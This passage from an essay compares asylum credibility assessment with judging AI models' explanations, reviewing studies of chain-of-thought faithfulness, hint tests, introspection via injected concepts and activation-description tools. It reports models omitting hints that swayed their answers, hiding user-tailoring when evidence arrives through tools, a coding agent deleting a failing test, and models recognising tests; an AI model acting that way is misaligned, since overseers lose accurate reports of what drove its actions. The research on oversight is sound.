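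Specialists rely on plausible reasoning text too. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and had GPT-4o classify how each one used it. In 217 papers, part of the method or a safety argument depended on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 treated chain of thought as a way of interpreting the model.

### Strange and true

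If Claude 3.5 Haiku had correctly described how it added 36 and 59, it would have said that it estimated the sum, separately worked out that the last digit was 5, and combined the two. Many people would find this less believable than carrying the one, because nobody taught them to add that way. An overseer who rewarded the more plausible explanation would therefore have rewarded the false claim that the model carried the one.

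Overseers may also misjudge a true account by assuming that a model has human motives. A coding agent might delete a failing test and, when asked why, cite the project's instruction that the test suite must always pass. The agent may have taken the instruction literally, but the overseer may suspect it of making excuses for sabotage, because a human programmer would know that the instruction meant "fix the code".

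Sweeney's objection also applies when an overseer dismisses evidence that a model hid something by reasoning that such a capable system would have hidden it better. A model can be very good at programming but bad at concealment, and the overseer is unlikely to see the attempts that succeed.

Research on how models behave can make a strange account easier for an overseer to believe, as Leach's fieldwork did for the court. But it goes out of date faster, because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. The overseer can check the explanation for the deleted test more directly by removing the line from the instructions and running the job again. If the agent deletes the test in 90 of 100 runs with the line and in 2 of 100 without it, the line was very probably the cause, however odd the explanation sounded.

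## Can a speaker explain why it acted as it did?

An adjudicator who asks an applicant why she waited four months to claim asylum assumes that she knows why. Adjudicators made this kind of assumption in 67% of the Canadian decisions that found the applicant had lied. Psychologists have found that people have some knowledge of their own memory, motives and reasoning, which they call metacognition, but that people also give false explanations they sincerely believe. Language models' explanations often omit things that changed their answers, but they still help an observer predict what the models will do in similar cases.

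### "I must have been confused"

An adjudicator may ask an applicant why she first said "three weeks" and now says "four". She may never have noticed the difference, in which case she can only guess at the reason. If she says "I must have been confused", the adjudicator may think she is evading the question, since that answer would fit any contradiction. If she gives a more specific reason, she may be making it up without realising.

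In *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026) went back to the 89 decisions to see how this assumption worked against applicants. One adjudicator noted that an applicant "could not provide any explanation" for leaving something out earlier. Another objected that an applicant had given different reasons for several omissions. Often the adjudicator did not believe the explanation. One rejected a man's explanation that he remembered an event badly because almost three years had passed. Another rejected a man's explanation that he had gone home because he thought the groups who wanted to harm him would have forgotten him after five years. So an adjudicator may disbelieve an applicant who gives no reason, several reasons, or one that sounds unlikely.

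The legal scholar Anthea Vogl has observed the same expectation in Australia, where decision-makers treat the applicant as an "omniscient narrator" of her own life. Evans Cameron and colleagues describe a hearing from Vogl's book in which the decision-maker wanted a woman to explain exactly why she had left her country on the day she did, and pressed her on why she would go to the police voluntarily if she feared the government. She may have had good reasons for both decisions, but few people could explain why they did something on one particular day and not two days later.

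### What people know about their own minds

Hynie and colleagues wanted to know how much insight an adjudicator can reasonably expect. They searched three databases for studies of how well adults understand their own thinking, screened 7,885 articles and read 427 in full. They kept 62 papers, which reported 108 studies. This was a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without grading the quality of each study. They included only work published from 2016 on, because by then psychologists had begun to reform their methods after many well-known findings failed to replicate.

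To establish a baseline, they also excluded studies of people with PTSD and other conditions that affect thinking, although many applicants have them. If healthy university students often misjudge their own minds, an adjudicator has no reason to treat the same failure in a refugee as a sign of lying.

The studies show that people usually have some awareness of how they reach a judgment. Eyewitnesses who are more confident that they picked the right face tend to be more accurate, although the relationship is only moderate. People also correctly expect to remember less after a long delay or a poor view.

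But people make large errors even about simple matters. When 262 Ukrainian students estimated their score on a memory test and predicted their score on the next one, more than half were wrong, mostly because they were overconfident. In another study, people described a local monument much worse than they had predicted. Hynie and colleagues point out that an applicant with the same misplaced confidence might volunteer a description, get it wrong and lose credibility. Experts misjudge themselves too. Psychologists who assess people for the courts knew that bias could affect them, but believed they could prevent it by trying to suppress it, which does not work.

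A small Dutch experiment comes closer to the questions adjudicators ask. Its 39 participants reported how much coping with negative emotions motivated their drinking, and the researchers then measured how much they drank after a stressful experience. Their reported motives did not predict how much they drank, but their reports of how they had behaved in the past did. This suggests that an adjudicator may learn more by asking what an applicant did than why.

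People can also use knowledge that they cannot put into words. Students in one experiment used the layout of objects effectively to memorise a display, but the cues they chose to help somebody else remember it implied a quite different idea of how such memory works. Similarly, an applicant may have written a short statement because the form had ten numbered lines, without realising that the lines influenced her. If the adjudicator later asks why she left out an arrest, she cannot give the real reason.

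When people don't know why they did something, they look for something that might have mattered and build a plausible explanation around it. Hynie and colleagues suggest that an applicant who does this at two hearings may give two different explanations, which could make an honest person look like a liar.

But most of these studies asked people to rate their confidence or predict a test score. Few asked them to explain a decision as important as leaving home, which someone may have thought about for weeks and discussed with relatives. More than half of the studies used students, and none took place in the Global South. Hynie and colleagues assume that problems in simple laboratory tasks will be worse in a hearing. That seems likely, but the review does not test it.

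Like the study of Kosovan and Bosnian refugees, the review shows how often a cue appears among people with no reason to lie. It doesn't cover how well liars explain themselves. Someone who invents a story may prepare a good reason for every decision in it, in which case a missing explanation could even be weak evidence of honesty.

### Sincere reasons that are false

Psychologists have argued about this since Nisbett and Wilson reviewed a set of experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People may not notice what influenced them, or may notice it without realising that it had any effect. They argued that people asked for a reason judge which cause seems plausible, and cited as evidence that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outside observers.

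*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that their review was selective and that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to want. It also criticised the comparison with observers, because people and observers might give the same explanation when both are right.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised an experiment showing that some explanations people give for their choices must be wrong. They showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, gave participants the face they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants often failed to notice and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

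According to the British Psychological Society, the reasons people gave for these false choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for real ones. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had missed the swap and were not just too polite to mention it. In a later experiment, the same researchers had people taste jam and smell tea, then switched the samples. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

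The experiments show that someone can sincerely give a false reason, and that the reason's detail and the speaker's confidence may not reveal that it is false. They do not show that people are usually wrong about why they made serious decisions. Most people care little which of two similar faces they prefer, and nobody expects a refugee to forget which country she fled.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can play a similar trick on a language model and compare its answers with and without the trick. A typical hint test has the following steps.

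1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model changes its answer to C.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and is acknowledged in the reasoning for 60 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 60%. The reasoning for the other 40 may look like an ordinary solution to the problem, but it omits the hint that changed the answer.

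Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models' answers shifted towards an expert's supposed opinion, or followed a pattern in the positions of earlier answers, while their explanations mentioned neither. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

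*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and Young scored the reasoning behind them in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase from a list of signs of the hint, such as a reference to the professor's belief, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

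The last column of the table comes from a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026). Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought separately from the answer the user sees. The column gives the share of hint-following cases in which keywords about the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Mentioned only in the reasoning |
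|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
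| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

How often the models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint and hardly at all on the size of the model. Claude judged that they acknowledged 79% of the hints attributed to a stolen answer key, 54% of those attributed to a professor and only 36% of those attributed to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation.

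The scoring method mattered too. For the professor's opinion, the phrases and panel gave 97%, while Claude gave 54%. Much of the gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. Whether that counts as an honest explanation depends on whether the overseer wants to know what the model noticed or what decided its answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 75% is also nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Readers therefore can't learn much about a model from a single percentage unless they also know the hints and the scoring rule.

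People who read only the final answer miss much more. In 67% of the hint-following cases in the companion study, the answer contained no keyword about the hint. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained one, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. In 12% of all cases, the keywords appeared in neither the answer nor the reasoning. Keyword searches are crude, and Young notes that they can miss a paraphrase. But the gap between answers and reasoning is so large that an overseer who can read the reasoning should not rely on the answer alone.

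### Hints in an inbox

An agent that works with a user's email and files can pick up a hint that isn't in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also supplied evidence of the user's views, such as being liberal or conservative. This evidence was either in the user's message or returned by a tool, as an email or browsing history would be. They then checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

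All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw messages than when a summary stated them. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Gema and colleagues set a demanding standard, because the reasoning has to state a decision as well as mention the user's views. They do not test whether the evidence caused each answer. Each issue had two sides, so some answers must have matched the user's views by coincidence, with no decision to record. Coincidence is less likely to explain the gap between tools and messages, because the text was identical in both. An overseer who has tested a model only with hints in the question may therefore overestimate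 how much its reasoning will reveal when it works as an agent.

### Asking for the hint directly

Overseers could order a model to report any hints. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this on 11 models in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 21% of trials, ranging from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3-235B, although the Qwen figure is based on few trials. These rates are not comparable with Young's because Mehta counted every trial, so a model that ignored the hint and answered correctly without mentioning it still counted as failing to report it.

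When Mehta told the models to look for hints and state what they found, the rate at which they reported hints rose to 100%. But in a control experiment with no hints, the models appeared to report one 68% of the time. Reports of a hint were therefore only about one and a half times as common when there was a hint as when there was none. The instruction also made the models less accurate and more likely to follow the hints.

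Both the 100% and the 68% may be too high, because the scoring counted words such as "hint" and "notice" as acknowledgments. A model that wrote "I notice no hints" would have counted as reporting a hint.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes 99% of the time. He concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But he asked in the same conversation, so a model could find the hint by rereading the text. A model that said yes may have noticed the hint only then, much as an applicant may work out a reason only when the adjudicator asks for one.

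### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few paragraphs cannot describe all the calculations across the network that produce a model's answer. When Zaman and Srivastava let models make more attempts at the reasoning, the hint appeared much more often, in some settings up to 90% of the time. They also found that a hint can change an answer by changing the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions it. In such cases, the written reasoning helps cause the answer without showing why the reasoning took the course it did.

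Their argument shows that an explanation can have some worth even if it omits a hint, but the omission may still matter a great deal to an overseer. If a model recommends a drug after reading an advertisement, a doctor needs to know about the advertisement, even if every medical reason in the explanation also influenced the recommendation.

A model's written reasoning can be more reliable on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If a model can answer a question at once, it may settle on a choice before it writes any reasoning, but it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down the intermediate steps. Hint tests with multiple-choice questions may therefore make reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder work.

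The test can also produce false positives. An unsure model may switch from B to C because of random sampling or a small change in wording, and the switch is then wrongly attributed to a hint pointing to C. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by leaving out the multiple-choice options so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. Barez and colleagues are among the strongest critics of relying on chain of thought, but they still recommend using it to monitor models. They ask researchers who treat it as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the results.

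### Can the explanation predict the next answer?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the idea that if an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, says that he has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a patient who differs in one or two ways, such as age, and guesses what the first model will say about him. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then give the first model the new case and check both guesses against its answer.

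They did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the score is 7 ÷ 25, or 28%. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

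Explanations made every model's answers easier to predict. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and prediction accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that doesn't always answer the same question the same way can't be fully predicted. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%, compared with 36% using the model's explanations.

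Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter where it came from. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. These substitutes scored between 28% and 33%, while the models' own explanations scored between 30% and 36% and were better in all five model families, by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people with observers. An outsider that knew only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The rest suggests that the models knew something about their own decisions that outsiders didn't, though far less than the headline scores might imply.

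Some explanations were badly misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, but it could not have been the whole reason for the first choice.

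### Why both results can hold

The hint test covers one influence, which the researchers planted to mislead the model, while the prediction test covers many ordinary influences, such as age and chest pain, that a model has no obvious reason to leave out. A model could do well on the prediction test by accurately describing how it weighs a patient's symptoms, yet do badly on the hint test by failing to mention that a professor's remark changed its diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues accept that they do not know how far their results apply to models that have a reason to misreport. They also note that their score is an average, so a good score does not rule out a few dangerous failures.

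An explanation can also lead to good predictions without being true. If older patients usually have higher cholesterol, an explanation that cites cholesterol may predict a model's diagnoses well even though the model relies on age. The overseer can find out which factor the model uses by testing it on young patients with high cholesterol and old patients with low cholesterol. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the one is harder to expose, because carrying the one gives the same correct sum as the method it actually used. The claim would score close to zero, since a predictor who knows arithmetic can guess the answer without it.

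A failed prediction shows that the explanation was wrong or incomplete, but not that the model lied. The model may have had no access to the real cause, like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. It may also have omitted the cause because it seemed unimportant, or concealed it. Adjudicators who treat a poor explanation as a lie overlook the first two possibilities, and overseers can easily do the same.

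An adjudicator can hardly ever run a prediction test. If a woman says she did not claim asylum in Germany because her brother lived in Canada, nobody can test whether she would have claimed it there if he hadn't. Hynie and colleagues recommend that when adjudicators find an explanation unconvincing, they consider whether something outside the applicant's awareness, such as the layout of a form, might explain what she did.

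An overseer can run the test whenever the task is repeatable. Suppose a company's agent refuses a refund and explains that the receipt was more than 30 days old. The overseer writes 100 new requests and asks a colleague to predict the agent's decisions, first without the explanation and then with it. If the colleague gets 70 right the first time and 85 the second, the explanation has halved the errors. The requests should also vary in ways the explanation doesn't mention, such as how rudely the customer writes. If the agent refuses most rude customers even when their receipts are recent, the colleague will predict those decisions wrongly, and the overseer will have found a reason that the agent left out.

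## How can a report about an inner state be tested?

Some asylum claims depend on something that only the applicant can observe. If a man says the police held him for three weeks, other people would have seen it, even if none of them can testify, but there may be nothing for a witness to see if he says he is attracted to men or has come to believe in Christ. Officials have tried quizzes, intimate questions and psychological tests, and have often compared the applicant with their own idea of a gay man or a Christian. With a language model, researchers can put a known state inside the model and check whether its report changes. So far, models sometimes detect the change, more often miss it, and frequently misidentify it.

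### How officials have tested faith

Asylum officials often test a claim of religious belief by quizzing applicants on doctrine or verses and counting wrong answers against them. They are treating knowledge of a religion as a measure of how sincerely someone believes in it, which is doubtful according to *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims*, which covers 21 studies of claims based on religion. Knowledge also depends on age, gender and schooling, and interpreters may not know the religion's vocabulary.

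An impostor, meanwhile, can study for the quiz. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of sincere believers fail it but only 10% of impostors do. Failing then has a likelihood ratio of one third, which makes it evidence of sincerity. An official who refuses everyone who fails will refuse sincere believers at three times the rate of impostors. Nobody knows the real figures because there is no independent record of who believes.

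Questions about religious practice give the official something more concrete, but people don't always practise a religion in the expected way. A convert from Islam may go to church and still keep a halal diet. In a Swedish study of 28 semi-secular people, most used more than one religious label for themselves, and the labels often changed between interviews. Officials seem to believe Eritrean Pentecostals more readily when their worship resembles that of European Pentecostals.

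Even applicants without a religion face expectations about how they came to their views. One official refused asylum to a humanist who knew little about Greek philosophers, apparently assuming that people reason their way out of a faith. A similar assumption can hurt converts who did not reason their way into one. A study of 124 refugees who had converted from Islam to Christianity found that some were drawn by affection for other believers and took part in church life before they believed. An official who asks such a person which doctrine persuaded them may get a poor answer. None of the 124 gave a self-interested motive, but few people would admit to one, and someone who converts after an asylum refusal has an obvious reason to pretend.

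Most of the 21 studies drew on published rulings, which tend to come from unusual cases. The studies show that officials make these mistakes, but not how often.

### How officials have tested sexuality

*(In)credibly queer?* (Selim, Lindblad and colleagues, 2024) reports that until the early 2010s, officials in Europe, North America and Australia commonly asked asylum applicants about their sexual conduct. Some rejected gay men who did not seem effeminate enough. Many others accepted that the applicant was gay but reasoned that he could stay safe in his own country by hiding it. After several high courts rejected that argument, officials increasingly refused claims on the ground that the applicant was not gay.

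The EU's highest court has ruled out some of the most intrusive tests of asylum seekers' sexual orientation. Haider, a doctoral researcher at the University of Göttingen, recounts that in *A, B and C* (2014) the court barred films of sexual acts as evidence because they violate human dignity. *F* (2018) concerned a Nigerian man who had applied for asylum in Hungary. The authorities found no contradictions in his statements but refused him because a psychologist's report had not confirmed that he was gay. The psychologist had used projective personality tests, which ask people to interpret ambiguous pictures, for example.

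The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018) reports that the judges held that such a test interferes disproportionately with private life and called the reliability of the report "at best, only limited". Officials may still use expert reports that respect fundamental rights, but may not base a decision on one alone, according to a summary in the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU*.

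Many officials now use an interview model called DSSH (difference, stigma, shame and harm), which was meant to replace questions about sex with questions about how applicants came to feel different and how others treated them. UNHCR has endorsed it, and several European countries use it. But the model also leads officials to expect a particular story, and they have disbelieved applicants who said they felt no shame.

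Selim and colleagues analysed 68 Finnish decisions from 2014 to 2020 that rejected asylum claims based on sexuality. Officials most often rejected these claims because they found the applicant's account of their sexuality too thin, inconsistent or implausible. In 28 of the cases, the immigration service refused protection again after a court had overturned an earlier refusal. The analysis leaves out successful claims, so it cannot show whether applicants whom officials believed told a more familiar story.

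Haider argues that shame, concealment and gradual self-recognition make up a Western account of growing up gay. A man from a place where same-sex desire has no name may have no such story, and officials may take the gaps in his account for lies. Someone who knows what officials expect can supply the story, so advisers can sell it. Even then it may not work, since officials have disbelieved some applicants for matching the stereotype too closely.

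Some legal scholars would avoid the question of identity. Persecutors act on what they think a person is, so a man whose neighbours take him for a Christian may need protection whatever he believes. Few courts have accepted this approach, perhaps because it makes it harder to refuse people who are in no real danger.

### When is a self-report evidence?

Models learn from so much human writing about thoughts and feelings that they can describe an inner state fluently whether or not they are in it. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, sets four conditions for a genuine self-report.

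A report about an inner state must be accurate, and the state must also cause the report, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Accuracy alone is not enough because a model may truthfully call itself a transformer (the usual design for a language model) because training taught it to, without drawing on any information about its own workings. An asylum official can't test for this causal link, because nobody can temporarily change an applicant's sexuality and ask him again.

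The influence must also be internal. A model that has mentioned bread in every sentence can infer from its own text that something is pushing it towards bread, as any reader could. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state, rather than just produce a word that the state made likely. Suppose a researcher stimulates activity that makes a model likely to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and add the likeliest word, which would give a correct answer even if the model had not noticed anything.

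### Planting a thought

To meet these conditions, Lindsey put the states into the model himself. To get the pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's internal activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the pattern to the model's activity, and in others he did not. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word and then named the concept correctly.

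At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one. To check whether the patterns had made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

In one odd failure, the model reported no injected thought after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

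Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, as the causal condition requires. But Lindsey had planted the intention it reported, so even a report with the right kind of cause can mislead someone who doesn't know where the state came from.

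### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) later repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 injected concepts. At the most favourable point in the network, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%. Neither ever named the right concept in more than 14% of trials. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

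If Qwen had partly recognised the injected concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, much as people, in Nisbett and Wilson's account, fill in a plausible reason.

Some of the apparent detection may also come from a tendency to agree. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials with an injection, and 16% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so agreement does not explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other settings, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

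Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models are reporting on their inner states even when they detect an injected thought. They added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these changes as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not reliably tell altered prompts from injected thoughts. They may only have been detecting that something was odd, regardless of its source.

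Other evidence is mixed on whether models confuse injected concepts with their input. Lindsey's models could copy out a sentence while also naming a concept he had injected as they read it, so they did not simply confuse the two. But in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that handle images sometimes reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an oddity can be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions in it or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small models picked the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team kept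 only the 300 concepts on which each model did best in a preliminary round. One of the models named a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

Singh and colleagues require more than a causal link between an inner state and the report of it. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of activity passed a threshold. It would be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection, and an overseer may not need to settle it. A smoke alarm is useful even though it can't identify what is burning. On the present evidence, a model's report that something is unusual deserves more weight than its account of what is unusual.

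### Why a denial proves little

An overseer will often want to rely on a model's statement that nothing is wrong, but these experiments give little support for doing so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a test of Gemma 3 27B before and after the researchers suppressed the internal pattern that leads it to refuse requests. They suspected that the training that teaches models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that half of all trials contain an injection.

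| | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 10.8% | 0% | close to 100% | 47% |
| Refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

A yes from the ordinary model is almost certainly correct, but a no lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 47%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. Suppressing refusal makes the denials more informative but also causes some false alarms.

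Training also seems to be what makes the reports informative. Before the same model was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, the researchers traced the improvement to training on pairs of better and worse answers.

A model's report can omit information present in its internal activity. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied injections, even though signs of detection appeared partway through the network and faded towards the end. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

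In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight small and medium-sized models while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than chance. Yet in the two models where he tested this, a simple statistical classifier reading the same activity could detect the change 75% and 96% of the time. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated less confidence in it when he had altered its activity.

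His models were about the same size as the models that did well in Zou and colleagues' study, so size alone cannot explain the disagreement. Zou's team chose concepts and settings that the models handled well, and asked a narrower question. Either way, an overseer who can read a model's activity may learn things the model's report leaves out.

### Tools that put activity into words

Raw activity is a long list of numbers, so researchers have built tools that translate it into sentences. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a short English description of the activity at a single point in the network. The second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt version is close to the original. For three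 Claude models, the rebuilt versions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild a state and still be false. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words that trigger a state, such as "sorry", and then explains that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list of words to rebuild the activity, so the score might hardly change if the explanation said instead that the model was guessing the reader's social class. Similarly, a witness's description can help the police pick a man out of a line-up without establishing what he did.

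The tool's creators accept much of this. They warn that the descriptions contain invented details, advise people to look for recurring themes, and check their own findings by other methods. According to one description, the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description and converted the difference into a change in the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state influenced the rhyme.

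Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest to make where overseers most need them. For example, a description may indicate that a model believes someone is testing it. The researchers confirmed that the underlying state changes between tests and real use, but it might only track the artificial formatting of test questions, and nobody has an independent record of what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld present no new experiments, so they do not show how often the descriptions are wrong. Their practical remedy is for overseers to separate the identification of a state from the claim about what that state does, and to treat the claim as a guess until someone has changed the state and watched the model's behaviour.

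The way the tool learns to write also resembles an asylum official's script. Before the main training, the describing copy is trained on summaries written by Claude, which stand in for what the model would be thinking at that point. The tool's creators acknowledge that this may bias the descriptions. A fluent sentence about a model's thoughts may therefore partly reflect how another model would describe them.

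### What an intervention can and cannot settle

Overseers can make the same error as asylum officials when they judge an AI's self-report by how well it fits their expectations. Some people expect a sophisticated model to describe a rich inner life, while others expect it to deny having one. If a developer trains the model towards either answer, the model will give it reliably, and the overseer will learn mostly about the training.

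An overseer with access to a model's network can test whether the model's reports match its inner states. People can't be tested this way because, as Ferrara points out, no experimenter can set a specific representation in a person's mind and then ask about it. With a model, the overseer could look for the activity that goes with doubt, strengthen it in half the runs, and see whether the model's stated confidence falls. If the answers get worse but the stated confidence stays the same, the overseer should stop relying on that stated confidence.

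Such a test covers only the states that the overseer plants. Lindsey accepts that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation and that it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use. A model that detects a strongly injected concept, such as "bread", might still fail to detect a faint inclination to cheat that arose during its work.

None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything. When Opus 4.1 called an injected thought "overly intense", Lindsey could confirm the injection but not the intensity, and he thinks the model may have made up such details. Sceptics such as Šekrst and Geld argue that models learn the words for inner states from training, so they could use them in the same way whether or not they experience anything.

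Others are more open to using self-reports. Perez and Long argued in 2023 that a model's report could be evidence about its states if it came from the model's own assessment rather than from imitating human text, and if researchers could check it by other means. Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious only when the subject represents itself as being in that state. On their view, finding such a representation in a model would bear on whether the model's state is conscious, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence of one. People who reject that theory could accept every result described here and still disagree about whether the model experienced anything.

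## What happens when speakers are prepared for the judge?

If an adjudicator treats consistency, detail and a familiar kind of story as signs of truth, applicants and their advisers can learn to provide them. Some advisers in Britain sell false accounts written to include these signs. Honest applicants also prepare, often with a lawyer, and may sound rehearsed as a result. Developers prepare language models through training that rewards some kinds of answer over others. Recent models also often identify a situation as a possible test.

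### Stories for sale

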